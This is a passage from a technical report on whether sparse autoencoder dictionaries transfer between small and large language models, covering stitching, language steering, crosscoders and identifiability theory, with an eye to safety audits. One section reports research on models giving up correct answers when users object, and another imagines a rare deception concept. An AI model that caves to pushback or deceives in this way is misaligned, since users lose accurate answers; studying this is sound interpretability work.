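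Activation frequency might also explain the pattern. Whatever it represents, a latent that activates often is likely to activate in all six versions and so count as structural. The stitch's loss also favours frequent latents. The researchers call the sorting noisy and their measure of transfer purely correlational.

Their experiment with probes shows that a failed transfer does not always mean that information is missing. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations or, here, from a few latents. Probes moved from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m without retraining worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets, but badly on code and language. When the researchers retrained the probes on the same transferred latents, accuracy returned almost to the level of the larger model's own dictionary, so the latents had carried the information and only the old probes'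 weights no longer fitted.

### Steering Gemma into other languages

Languages give a clearer test because Chen and colleagues could check separately whether each model represented a language and whether the map preserved it. For each of 20 European languages, they computed a steering vector from the difference between a model's average activation on text in that language and on English text. They then held the activation's component along that vector at its typical value for the language while the model answered 163 prompts that did not ask for that language, and recorded the share of answers written in it.

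| Language | 2B, own vector | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Greek | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Swedish | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Czech | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| French | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Hungarian | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The German vector transferred from the 2B model works almost as well in the 9B model as the larger model's own vector, at 83% against 85%. The transferred Greek vector works only 4% of the time, against 87% for the 9B model's own. Both models represent Greek, since the 2B model's own Greek vector works 85% of the time, so the low transfer score reflects a loss in the stitch between the models rather than a concept missing from the smaller one. This is probably because the stitch was trained on little Greek, as Chen and colleagues found that languages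 more common in web text transferred better.

A failed transfer therefore doesn't prove that only the larger model has the concept. A model may also have a concept even if the vector found in that model works poorly. The 9B model's own French vector works only 9% of the time, while the one from the 2B model works 69% of the time. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese show the same pattern. The 9B model can evidently write French, so the problem is how its own vector was found or applied. For Hungarian, both vectors fail in the 9B model, but it is unlikely that the larger model has lost a language that the smaller one knows.

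None of the 20 languages is a convincing example of a concept that only the larger model represents. For every language where the 9B model's own vector worked at least 30% of the time, the 2B model's own vector also worked to some extent. Slovak had the largest relative gap, with vectors that worked 19% of the time in the 2B model and 40% in the 9B model. However, languages are very broad concepts, and narrower ones could behave differently.

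### Matching separately trained dictionaries

In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared separate dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which avoids the stitch. They paired latents whose activations correlated most strongly on the same text, then compared the paired dictionaries with the canonical correlation technique that Chen and colleagues used to choose layers. The score reached 0.73 between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one. Other pairs of middle layers scored between 0.64 and 0.71, early layers scored about 0.35, and random pairings stayed below 0.04.

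A second measure, which compares the distances between latents within each dictionary, never exceeded 0.22. So the two dictionaries cover similar spaces but arrange their latents rather differently. Son and colleagues read their results as support for universality. However, their one-to-one pairing continues until one dictionary runs out of latents, however poor the remaining pairs are, so it doesn't show how many latents lack a real partner.

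Some sets of concepts look very similar in models of different sizes. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared how instruction-tuned models arrange emotions relative to one another. The arrangements in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.919, higher than for any other pair of instruction-tuned models in the study. Model family mattered more than size for these common concepts.

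Before attributing unmatched latents to model size, researchers would need to know how many go unmatched for other reasons. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) provides a baseline by comparing Pythia-160M with Mamba, a model of similar size but a different architecture. For each Pythia latent, the study found the most strongly correlated Mamba latent, and these correlations averaged 0.74. The average was 0.76 against a second Pythia model trained from another seed, and only 0.81 against a second dictionary for the same Pythia model. Nearly three quarters of the shortfall from a perfect 1 was therefore present even when both dictionaries were for the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seed shared just 30% of their latents.

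The noise is worst for complex concepts, the kind we might expect a larger model to add. Wang and colleagues found that the best matches were mostly simple latents, such as those for a word, a prefix or a punctuation mark. Latents for more complex themes often correlated at only 0.3 to 0.8, because two latents can respond to the same theme but activate most strongly on different examples. So if a latent in the 9B model's dictionary has no good match in the 2B model's, it might represent a concept that only the larger model has, but it might equally represent a complex concept that both models share.

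### One dictionary for several models

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained jointly on two models. Each latent has one activation value for a piece of text and a separate decoder direction for each model. If one model's direction has a length close to zero, the latent belongs only to the other model. A crosscoder trained on a small and a large model should in principle identify the concepts that only the large model represents.

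Crosscoders favour shared latents because a latent that both models use lowers two reconstruction errors, while an exclusive latent lowers only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model or the other. Every design they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

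Jiralerspong and Bricken's own design reserves some latents for each model and fixes those latents' decoder directions at zero in the other model. It recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, but it also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive. They consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a concept is worse than flagging too many.

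On real models, they found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B. These models are about the same size, so the differences presumably come from training. They also compared GPT-OSS-20B with a smaller model, an 8B Qwen model from DeepSeek, and found that the larger one had a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. But a refusal policy is much more likely to reflect a developer's choices than a model's size.

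Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether each latent was exclusive to one model by using a linear map to move its direction into the other. They steered both models, had a language model judge how similar the effects were, and scored the latent as exclusive if the effects differed. This test has the same weakness as the language experiment. Greek would look exclusive to Gemma 2 2B because its vector has almost no effect when moved to the 9B model.

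In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) used a crosscoder to compare two small models trained on the same data. One was a dense model, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The crosscoder had 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. Both models used the same number of parameters per token, so the mixture-of-experts model had more parameters in total, but it had fewer exclusive latents.

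These counts depend on the training setup. Chaudhari and colleagues had to raise the penalty on shared latents, relative to exclusive ones, to about 0.7, although earlier work had recommended 0.1 to 0.2. They also suspected that an ordinary crosscoder overestimates sharing, because many of its shared latents had nearly perpendicular decoder directions in the two models. This is weak evidence, because independently trained models have unrelated axes, so even a shared concept could have perpendicular directions.

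A dictionary built for sharing can work well across models of similar size. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four models of about 1B parameters from different families. It explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. They then froze the shared latents and added Qwen3.5-2B by training only a new encoder and decoder for it. This explained 97% as much variance as Qwen3.5-2B's own dictionary.

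This is good evidence that models converge on whatever accounts for most of the variance. But Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their averages give little weight to rare tokens, and that nobody has tested the method on larger models.

### What feature counts measure

In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) report the most striking growth in the number of interpretable features with model size. They trained a TopK SAE that reads each token's activation from whichever layer matters most for the prediction. They counted 433 interpretable features in a 0.5B model and 14,022 in an 8B model, and concluded that larger models contain more separable factors.

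| Model | Latents | Counted features | Share of latents counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7,168 | 433 | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16,384 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28,672 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 | 14,022 | 43% |

The two extremes belong to different model families, and one's dictionary is more than four times as large as the other's. Zeng and colleagues always used eight latents per activation dimension and allowed more latents to be active per token in larger models. The count rises 2.6-fold within the Llama family, where the dictionary doubles in size, and about 31-fold within the Qwen family, where the dictionary quadruples.

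Zeng and colleagues' counting rule probably explains much of the Qwen jump. They count a latent only if its activation exceeds 15 and it has at least four active contexts. Before training, they rescale each of the model's activation vectors so that its d entries have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This gives the vector a length of √d, which is about 30 for the 0.5B model and 64 for the 8B model. If decoder directions have length one, as they usually do, a latent in the 0.5B model must contribute a vector half as long as the entire activation to be counted, while one in the 8B model can contribute a vector less than a quarter as long.

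In the 0.5B dictionary, 99.9% of latents activated at least once, but most failed to reach the threshold. The choice of method also has an effect comparable to model size. On Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary TopK SAE gave 2,916 counted features, a little over half as many as Zeng and colleagues' method.

Even a fair count of latents would not measure how many concepts a model represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that larger dictionaries may learn concepts that smaller ones miss, but may also learn narrower combinations of concepts to improve sparsity. In text-embedding models, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) finds that larger dictionaries have about as many broad features as smaller ones, but more narrow ones. Giving a larger model a larger dictionary would therefore produce more latents, and narrower ones, even if both models represented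 the same concepts.

### What does change with size

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids that problem by using 16,384 latents, with 20 active per token, for each of ten models between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. Each latent learns how far its activation carries over from one token to the next. Latents in larger models typically persisted longer. The rank correlation between model size and median persistence was 0.927 across all ten models and 0.893 within the seven Pythia models. This may be because larger models have more capacity to follow long contexts, but the study did not test that explanation.

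Latents tied to single tokens become less common in larger models. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that they make up 0.47% of latents for Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% for Gemma 2 9B. Dictionaries from another project had almost none at the 8B scale, so the shares can be compared only within one set of dictionaries. Both results suggest that larger models represent more about context and relatively less about individual words. Neither identifies a new concept, since a larger model could keep track of a familiar topic for longer.

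The best candidate for a concept that only larger models represent concerns abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested eight Qwen and Llama models, from 0.5B to 14B parameters, using 568 trivia questions. They looked for a direction that separated responses where a model switched to a wrong answer from responses where it kept the correct one. They compared only responses to the same question, so that the direction could not just track difficulty, and scored it on questions that were not used to fit it.

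The score is the probability that a randomly chosen switch lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen hold, so 0.5 is chance level. Aamir and Bin Adil set a passing threshold of 0.70 before collecting data. Every model up to 3B fell short, including Qwen 3B at 0.617. Qwen 7B scored 0.778, Qwen 14B 0.720 and Llama 8B 0.710. As a control, they used the same procedure to detect whether the user had objected, and it worked perfectly in all eight models.

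Removing the direction from Qwen 7B cut the rate of switching by 4.8 percentage points, or roughly a quarter. Removing it had no clear effect in Llama 8B, whose direction barely passed, or in Qwen 1.5B, whose direction failed. The 1.5B result does not rule out an effect as large as the one in the 7B model, because its confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1.

Models smaller than 7B also give in to objections, and with worse results. In Qwen 0.5B, objections turned five correct answers wrong for every wrong answer they corrected, compared with 0.7 in Qwen 14B. But a usable linear direction for giving in, which is the form of concept an SAE is designed to find, seems to first appear between 3B and 7B. This difference may be one of degree, because Llama's scores climb gradually and the smaller models may have a weaker version of the same direction.

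No published comparison of two models supports an estimate of how many concepts only the larger one represents. My best guess is that some exist, and that most are specific meanings or facts about how a long text or conversation has developed. A smaller model's dictionary is likely to cover grammar, punctuation and common languages well, but it is less likely to cover a concept like giving in under pressure, which is closer to what a safety auditor would want to find.

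## When is there only one right dictionary?

Suppose a larger model represents giving in under pressure and the smaller one doesn't. Whether a warm start can hide that concept depends partly on how many dictionaries fit the larger model's activations. If only one does, any run that fits them perfectly ends at that dictionary, wherever it started. If several fit equally well, the starting weights can determine which one training produces.

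Discussions of whether there is only one right dictionary often confuse three problems. First, a single dictionary may allow two explanations of the same activation. Second, two different dictionaries may fit the full set of activations. Third, training may fail to find the right dictionary even when only one fits, which is a fault of the algorithm rather than the data.

### Two explanations from one dictionary

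Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary can leave the latent values undetermined. Their construction puts four directions in one plane, for example (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The activation (3, 3) is three times the first direction plus three times the second. It is also √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth. An SAE with two active latents could reconstruct the activation exactly with either pair, so the activation alone does not determine which pair is right.

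The ambiguity arises because a small set of directions can cancel out. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so the spark here is 3. If an activation has two different codes (sets of latent values), each with at most k active latents, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k directions that sums to zero. No such combination exists when the spark is above 2k, so the code is unique.

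Because SAE latents can't be negative, a code can be unique even when the spark condition fails. The three directions at 120 degrees from the start of the report also have a spark of 3, which guarantees unique codes for only one active concept. But when the first two concepts are both present at strength 2, (2, 2, 0) is the only non-negative code with at most two active latents. The activation therefore contained enough information to recover the strengths, but the encoder in that example used a single round of inner products and got 1 and 1.

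*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of encoder error on artificial data with 3,072 known concepts. A TopK SAE learned directions that matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.98, but its latent values correlated with the concepts' true strengths at only 0.86. Keeping the dictionary fixed and searching for the best code for each activation separately raised the correlation to 0.95.

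### What the classical conditions cover at realistic size

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is NP-hard, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, note, so researchers look for substitutes. The simplest is mutual coherence, written μ, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. If some set of s unit directions sums to zero, the direction with the largest weight must be cancelled by the other s − 1, and each of those can cancel at most a fraction μ of it. So s must be at least 1 + 1/μ, and codes are unique whenever

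$$k<\tfrac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right)$$

Unfortunately, μ can't be very small in a crowded space. For m directions in d dimensions, the Welch bound gives

$$\mu\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}}$$

The larger Pythia model has 768 dimensions and its dictionary has 32,768 latents, which gives a bound of 0.036. Even in a perfectly spread-out dictionary of that size, codes are guaranteed to be unique only with at most 14 active latents, and the Pythia SAEs used 64.

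The latents in real dictionaries are not perfectly spread out. Coherence depends only on the most similar pair, so one pair of similar latents is enough to make it too high. A condition based on spark is much easier to satisfy, because 768 random directions in 768 dimensions are linearly independent with probability one.

| 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions | Condition | Active latents covered |
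|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible coherence, 0.036 | coherence | 14 |
| Random directions, coherence about 0.21 | coherence | 2 |
| Any dictionary with one pair at cosine 0.5 | coherence | 1 |
| Random directions, spark 769 | spark | 384 |

The coherence condition is therefore sufficient but far from necessary, and failing it at 64 active latents is not evidence that codes are ambiguous. The spark condition's weakness is that it applies only to exact reconstruction. The spark can still be 769 when two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.999, even though swapping one for the other barely changes the reconstruction.

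The restricted isometry property deals with approximate reconstruction. It holds at level δ if, for every code z with at most a given number of active latents,

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2\;\le\;\|Dz\|^2\;\le\;(1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

where D is the matrix of decoder directions. In other words, small sets of directions behave almost as if they were perpendicular. Suppose the property holds for up to 2k active latents, and two codes with k active latents each reconstruct the same activation to within ε. Their reconstructions differ by at most 2ε, so the codes themselves differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5 that is 0.28, small enough to keep strong latents recognisable.

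*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives the number of dimensions needed, for random directions, to recover a code with k active latents out of m as C·k·log(m/k), where C is a constant. For 64 active latents out of 32,768, this is about 400C. Pythia's 768 dimensions are enough if C is below 1.9, so the Pythia setting is borderline.

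### When the activations determine the dictionary

So far we have assumed that the dictionary is known. Hillar and Sommer study when the data alone determine it. They define a set of activations as having a unique sparse coding if any two ways of writing it with k active latents differ only in the order and scale of the latents. This is as much identifiability as a researcher could want, because order and scale don't affect which concepts the latents represent.

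If only one concept is active at a time, each activation is a multiple of that concept's direction. Another dictionary that reconstructs the activation with a single active latent needs a latent along the same line. Two concepts can't share that latent, because their directions differ. Because there are exactly as many latents as concepts, the m concepts take up all m latents, and the second dictionary has the same directions as the first.

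Activations that combine the same k concepts fill a k-dimensional subspace. Any other dictionary must span that subspace with k of its own directions. If two combinations share only one concept, their subspaces meet in a line along that concept's direction. Enough overlapping combinations therefore determine every concept's direction. Hillar and Sommer prove that if the spark condition holds, k + 1 random samples of each possible combination are enough, with probability one.

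For 64 concepts out of 32,768, the theorem's count is roughly 5 × 10²⁰¹ samples, far more than there will ever be tokens. But this is only an upper limit on the number needed. Choi and colleagues recovered almost every concept from a million artificial activations, in settings with 12,288 concepts and about 60 present at a time. For those settings, the theorem's count would be about 10¹⁶⁵ and the coherence condition would have covered at most 14 concepts at a time, so both classical guarantees were extremely pessimistic.

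The variety of combinations of concepts matters more than the number of samples. If a model always represents two concepts together and in the same proportion, only their sum appears in the activations, and no amount of text can separate them. Nelson and colleagues require that for every concept, there are two observed combinations that share only that concept, and that for every pair of concepts, there are two combinations with nothing in common that contain one each. The strengths of the concepts within a combination must also vary enough for the activations to span its subspace.

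This could be a problem for concepts that only larger models represent. A concept that appears on few tokens appears in few combinations with other concepts, and those combinations may be similar. If a larger model represented a rare kind of deception only in conversations about software testing, the activations might not be enough to separate the deception from the topic. More ordinary web text would not help much, but a few hundred examples of the same deception in other settings might.

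### What training an SAE adds to the problem

These theorems assume a method that reconstructs every activation exactly with k active latents. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that TopK SAEs come close to this, because the TopK rule enforces the sparsity and training reduces the reconstruction error. If the encoder also recovers every code from the activation that code produces, the spark condition follows, since two codes with the same activation would have to be equal. A trained encoder does this only approximately, and only for the codes that arose in training.

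Song and colleagues tested the idea on 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, with three present at a time. They used 50,000 samples, or about 89 for each of the 560 possible combinations, while Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires only four. Random directions also satisfy the spark condition at this size, so the data should determine the dictionary. TopK SAEs matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, but standard SAEs reached only 0.63. The standard SAE's errors must therefore come from its objective or its training rather than from ambiguity in the data.

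The gap is much wider at realistic sizes. The table gives Choi and colleagues' results for TopK SAEs with 768 dimensions and as many latents as concepts. The concepts are equally common, and about 60 are present at a time.

| Concepts and latents | Average cosine with the true directions |
|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.18 |

The last score is only slightly better than random directions would get. Choi and colleagues' own method replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best code for each activation, then updates the dictionary using those codes. It recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried, including ones where a few concepts were very common and most were rare. The activations evidently contained enough information to find the dictionary, which the TopK SAEs failed to use.

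So when two SAEs trained on the same activations disagree, ambiguous data are only one possible reason. The comparison is limited, though, because the artificial concepts had random directions and occurred independently of each other, which made them easier to recover, and the researchers knew how many latents to use.

### Guarantees for SAEs themselves

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an SAE that uses the same directions to encode and decode, has no bias terms and minimises only reconstruction error. The paper proves that the true directions are an optimal solution when concepts are extremely sparse, meaning that almost every activation contains at most one concept.

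The SAE can go wrong when more concepts are present at once. In one of their examples, two concepts have opposite directions, (0, 1) and (0, −1), and strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. They nearly cancel, so the SAE assigns 0.2 to one and zero to the other. The activation retains only the difference between the strengths, so changing the SAE's starting weights can't recover the original values.

Another condition of the recovery theorem is that no two concept directions have a positive inner product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this, so in Pythia-160m's 768-dimensional space the theorem covers at most 1,536 concepts. A dictionary with 32,768 latents is meant to find many more. Cui and colleagues also prove that the solution is unique, but only if there are exactly as many latents as concepts.

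*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a training algorithm called bias adaptation recovers every concept if the data follow the paper's statistical model and meet certain conditions. In that statistical model, each activation is a sparse, non-negative mixture of concepts. For instance, a language model's activation just before the word "burglary" might combine "muddy footprint" with "broken window". Bias adaptation adjusts each latent's bias during training so that the latent activates sometimes, but not too often.

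This result is stronger than showing that the right dictionary has the lowest loss, since it also shows that training finds that dictionary. But the proof relies partly on the good initialization that a sufficiently wide random network provides. A dictionary inherited from another model isn't random, so the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a warm start.

Nelson and colleagues come closest to a theorem about SAEs as people use them. They require the restricted isometry property only for combinations of latents that actually occur, so it can be measured. If two SAEs both satisfy it, the data are varied enough, and both reconstruct every activation accurately enough, then their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree, and the disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. While formalising the proof in Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the researchers found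 that their original assumption about variety was too weak, and they repaired the proof with a stronger one.

The theorem's accuracy requirement is very strict. With 40 active latents and activations of length 1, the largest error it could allow is 1/152, or 0.7% of the activation's length. The most accurate dictionary that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M has a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a typical error of 38%. The theorem explains what would make dictionaries agree, but it doesn't guarantee agreement among the dictionaries anyone has trained on that model.

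Nelson and colleagues also found that lower error doesn't always bring more agreement. Giving the encoder several steps to refine its code raised the average cosine between independently trained dictionaries from 0.93 to 0.999 on artificial data. On Pythia-160M, it produced the lowest error of any version, but the cosine fell from 0.86 to 0.80. They suspect the problem is the optimisation, because the more flexible encoder can clearly fit the data.

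### Zero error without one true concept

Tang and colleagues show that reconstruction error can be a very poor sign of whether an SAE has learned the true concept directions. When concepts appear one at a time, an SAE has zero loss if and only if it reconstructs each concept's direction exactly. If it has more latents than concepts, many different sets of latents can do this, and some include none of the true directions.

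An example needs only two concepts, on (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three latents. Let the latents encode and decode along

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,\,1),\qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,\,-1),\qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(-1,\,1)$$

When the first concept is present at strength 1, the first two latents each take the value 0.71 and the third stays at zero. Their contributions are (½, ½) and (½, −½), which add up to (1, 0). The second concept activates the first and third latents, whose contributions add up to (0, 1). Reconstruction is perfect, yet every latent is 45 degrees from the nearest concept axis. This also shows why Cui and colleagues need equal numbers of latents and concepts for uniqueness, since one extra latent is enough here to make the dictionary non-unique.

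A sparsity constraint such as TopK with k = 1 would rule out this solution, because it uses two latents where one would do. An L1 penalty would also disfavor it, because its latent values add up to 1.41 for each concept, compared with 1 for the true dictionary. The example therefore doesn't contradict Hillar and Sommer, who fix both the number of latents and the number active. In practice, researchers choose both numbers without knowing how many concepts a model represents, and setting k too high would allow solutions like this one again.

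Tang and colleagues' artificial benchmark has 1,000 concepts in 768 dimensions, and the SAEs have 16,000 latents. TopK SAEs found 85% of the concepts, counting a match only above 0.95. ReLU SAEs found none. The theory doesn't cover this benchmark, because it assumes about one concept per activation and the benchmark has about ten. Still, the TopK result shows that an SAE can recover most concepts with far more latents than concepts, even though the surplus removes the guarantee.

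The number of latents also changes which dictionary is best. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, studies the properties every optimal dictionary must have under an L1 penalty, without assuming any true concepts. One result is that no latent in an optimal dictionary activates only when another latent is active.

Giving in under pressure is a natural test case because a model can do it only after a user has objected. Suppose "the user objected" lies on (1, 0) and giving in adds (0, 1). An objection that the model resists then produces (1, 0), and one that it gives in to produces (1, 1). A dictionary with the two original directions needs latent values that add up to 2 to reconstruct (1, 1). If (1, 1)/√2 replaces (0, 1), a single latent with a value of about 1.41 is enough. The L1 penalty therefore favours one latent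 for "objected and resisted" and another for "objected and gave in", with no general latent for objections. An auditor would still have a latent for giving in, but would be wrong to read the "objected and resisted" latent as detecting every objection.

Under a TopK rule that allows two active latents, both dictionaries reconstruct these activations perfectly, so the loss can't be used to choose between them. Widening the dictionary doesn't solve this. Dorrell shows that with about N²/2 latents for N activations, the problem becomes convex and has no poor local optima. But a million tokens would require 500 billion latents, and at that width the optimal dictionary divides the data by individual direction rather than by anything resembling a concept.

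### When the start can choose

If the larger model's activations determine only one dictionary, starting from a smaller model's dictionary can change only how training reaches it. A concept that only the larger model represents would be part of that dictionary, and leaving it out would cause errors that rearranging the other latents could not remove. The inherited dictionary could not be another solution, because the rank limit keeps it from reconstructing all of the larger model's activations.

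A dictionary's starting point matters when it has too few latents, as "Scaling Monosemanticity" suggests was true even of its 34-million-latent dictionary. Suppose a larger model has three equally common concepts on perpendicular axes and appears to use one at a time, and we train an SAE on it with two latents and no bias terms. The best SAE leaves a third of the squared length unexplained. It can represent any two of the concepts and drop the third, or represent one and merge the other two, and all these solutions have the same loss.

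If the smaller model had only the first two concepts, its dictionary is already one of the optimal solutions. Further training on the larger model can't improve it, so a dictionary started from it would always miss the third concept, which only the larger model represents. A dictionary trained from scratch would also miss something, but different seeds could miss different concepts, so several runs together might find all three.

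The tie breaks if the concepts are not equally common. If the third concept appears 10% of the time and the others 45% each, dropping the third gives the lowest error whatever the starting point. In that case the warm start doesn't cause the omission, because the best dictionary of that size also leaves the concept out.

Real dictionaries probably contain both cases. If each rare concept accounts for a thousandth of one percent of the variance, as in the earlier estimate, a dictionary with 90% explained variance could lack 10,000 of them. Many of these concepts would contribute almost equally to the loss, so a dictionary with room for only some could include one set or another with little effect on the loss. Concepts inherited from the smaller model would be more likely to be included, since they already have latents.

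## Can training get stuck near a poor starting dictionary?

When several dictionaries are equally good, the starting weights can affect which one training reaches. Training can also stop at a spurious fixed point, a dictionary that is worse than the best one available. If such a point is close to the smaller model's dictionary, a warm start could end there and miss a concept that the larger model's activations clearly contain.

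Most of the theory concerns algorithms that predate SAEs and alternate between two steps. They hold the dictionary fixed and search for the best sparse code for each signal, then hold the codes fixed and improve the dictionary. The signals correspond to model activations, and each direction in a dictionary is called an "atom".

### How good must the start be?

Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, prove that such an algorithm finds the true dictionary if every starting atom is close enough to a true one. With s atoms active in each signal and every atom of length one, "close enough" means a distance below

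$$\frac{1}{2592\,s^2}$$

If training starts within the required distance, the bound on the error at least halves in each round. For the 64 active latents in the Pythia dictionaries, that distance would be about one ten-millionth. Another of the theorem's conditions, with its constants written out, can't hold in fewer than 2.5 billion dimensions, even with only one active latent. The theorem establishes that a region of guaranteed success exists, but doesn't indicate how large that region is in practice.

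*Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning* (Ruetz and Schnass, 2023) widens the region of guaranteed convergence for two standard algorithms to a distance of order 1/log K, where K is the number of atoms. For 32,768 atoms, that distance is about 0.1, or a cosine of 0.995, and the theorem's constants shrink it further. This requirement is still far stricter than the cosine of 0.7 that researchers accept as a match between two latents.

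Both algorithms can also succeed from much further away if no two starting atoms point at the same true atom. Roughly, each starting atom must overlap with its own true atom about log K times more than any other starting atom does, and the starting dictionary must be well spread out. In simulations, Schnass (2018), *Dictionary learning*, found that a related algorithm, ITKrM, succeeded when each starting atom was one part true atom to four parts random noise, which gives a cosine of 0.24 with the true atom.

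Guarantees for a completely random start are harder to obtain. Chatterji and Bartlett (2017) claimed one in *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning*, but later published an erratum saying the claim was wrong. Their corrected theorem requires every number in the starting dictionary to be close to its true value.

All these conditions depend on the worst-matched atom. If the larger model has even one concept that no inherited latent points at, a warm start doesn't meet the conditions, however good the other latents are. Training may still succeed, but the theorems don't guarantee it. Ruetz and Schnass leave to future work the case where most atoms converge but some don't.

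Their theorem allows some atoms to be rarer than others, which is more realistic for language models. However, the number of signals it requires grows with the cube of the rarest atom's rarity, so if that atom is ten times rarer, it needs a thousand times as many signals. They expect a better proof would reduce this to about 30 times as many.

### One atom learned twice, two atoms blended

Schnass ran a small experiment to see what the failures look like. The true dictionary had 48 atoms in 32 dimensions: the 32 coordinate axes and 16 other directions, each with a cosine of about ±0.18 with every axis. Each signal combined two atoms at nearly equal strengths, with random signs and some noise. ITKrM ran for 25 rounds from each of ten random starting dictionaries, with 20,000 new signals in each round.

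None of the ten runs found all 48 atoms. Four runs found 46 and six found 44. The number missing was always even because, for every two missing atoms, the learned dictionary contained an extra copy of one true atom and one learned atom halfway between the missing two.

To see why this state is stable, call the duplicated atom $a_1$ and the missing atoms $a_2$ and $a_3$, and suppose they are perpendicular. The blend is $(a_2+a_3)/\sqrt2$. For each signal, ITKrM picks the learned atoms that overlap with it most and subtracts the part they explain together, leaving a residual. It then updates each picked atom using the residual plus the part of the signal that lies along that atom, averaged over all signals.

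Take a signal that contains $a_2$ but neither $a_1$ nor $a_3$. The algorithm picks the blend, because its cosine with $a_2$ is 0.71. Leaving out the signal's other atom, which the dictionary already explains, we get

$$\underbrace{\tfrac12(a_2+a_3)}_{\text{along the blend}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12(a_2-a_3)}_{\text{residual}}=a_2$$

This signal pulls the blend towards $a_2$, and a signal containing $a_3$ pulls it equally hard towards $a_3$. The two atoms are equally common, so the average is again an equal blend of the two.

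The two copies of $a_1$ stay where they are because the algorithm picks them mainly for signals that contain $a_1$, and over many such signals the residuals roughly cancel. The algorithm uses the blend for signals containing $a_2$ or $a_3$ alone, so nothing moves a copy towards a missing atom. Schnass's argument is a proof sketch for signals without noise, but it matches the experimental results. She concludes that no alternating algorithm is likely to escape from such a state in a reasonable number of rounds.

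A similar structure appears in k-means, which sorts data into groups around k centres. *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means* (2020) proves that when the true groups are well separated, wrong solutions put several centres on one group or one centre between several groups. Solutions in which several centres jointly cover several groups are unstable.

This can happen even when the starting dictionary has no near-duplicate atoms. Two starting atoms can be perpendicular to each other and still each have a cosine of 0.71 with the same true atom, and both then move toward it. Schnass built a starting dictionary in which no two atoms had a cosine above 0.52, and the algorithm still missed 16 atoms. According to Ruetz and Schnass, starting dictionaries built the same way also make the two algorithms they study converge to a wrong dictionary.

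A random start reaches such a state by accident, but a warm start could begin in one if the smaller model's dictionary uses two latents for one common concept and a single latent where the larger model has two concepts. The transferred dictionary would then already represent the first concept twice and blend the other two. This is an inference from Schnass's result, because she studied only a single set of signals.

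In her experiment, an extra copy of one atom makes the dictionary miss another, because it has exactly as many atoms as it needs. A dictionary with spare latents could hold a few copies without missing any concepts as a result. But dictionaries usually seem to have fewer latents than the model has concepts, so each copy takes up a latent that could have represented another concept.

### The same trap with a dead latent

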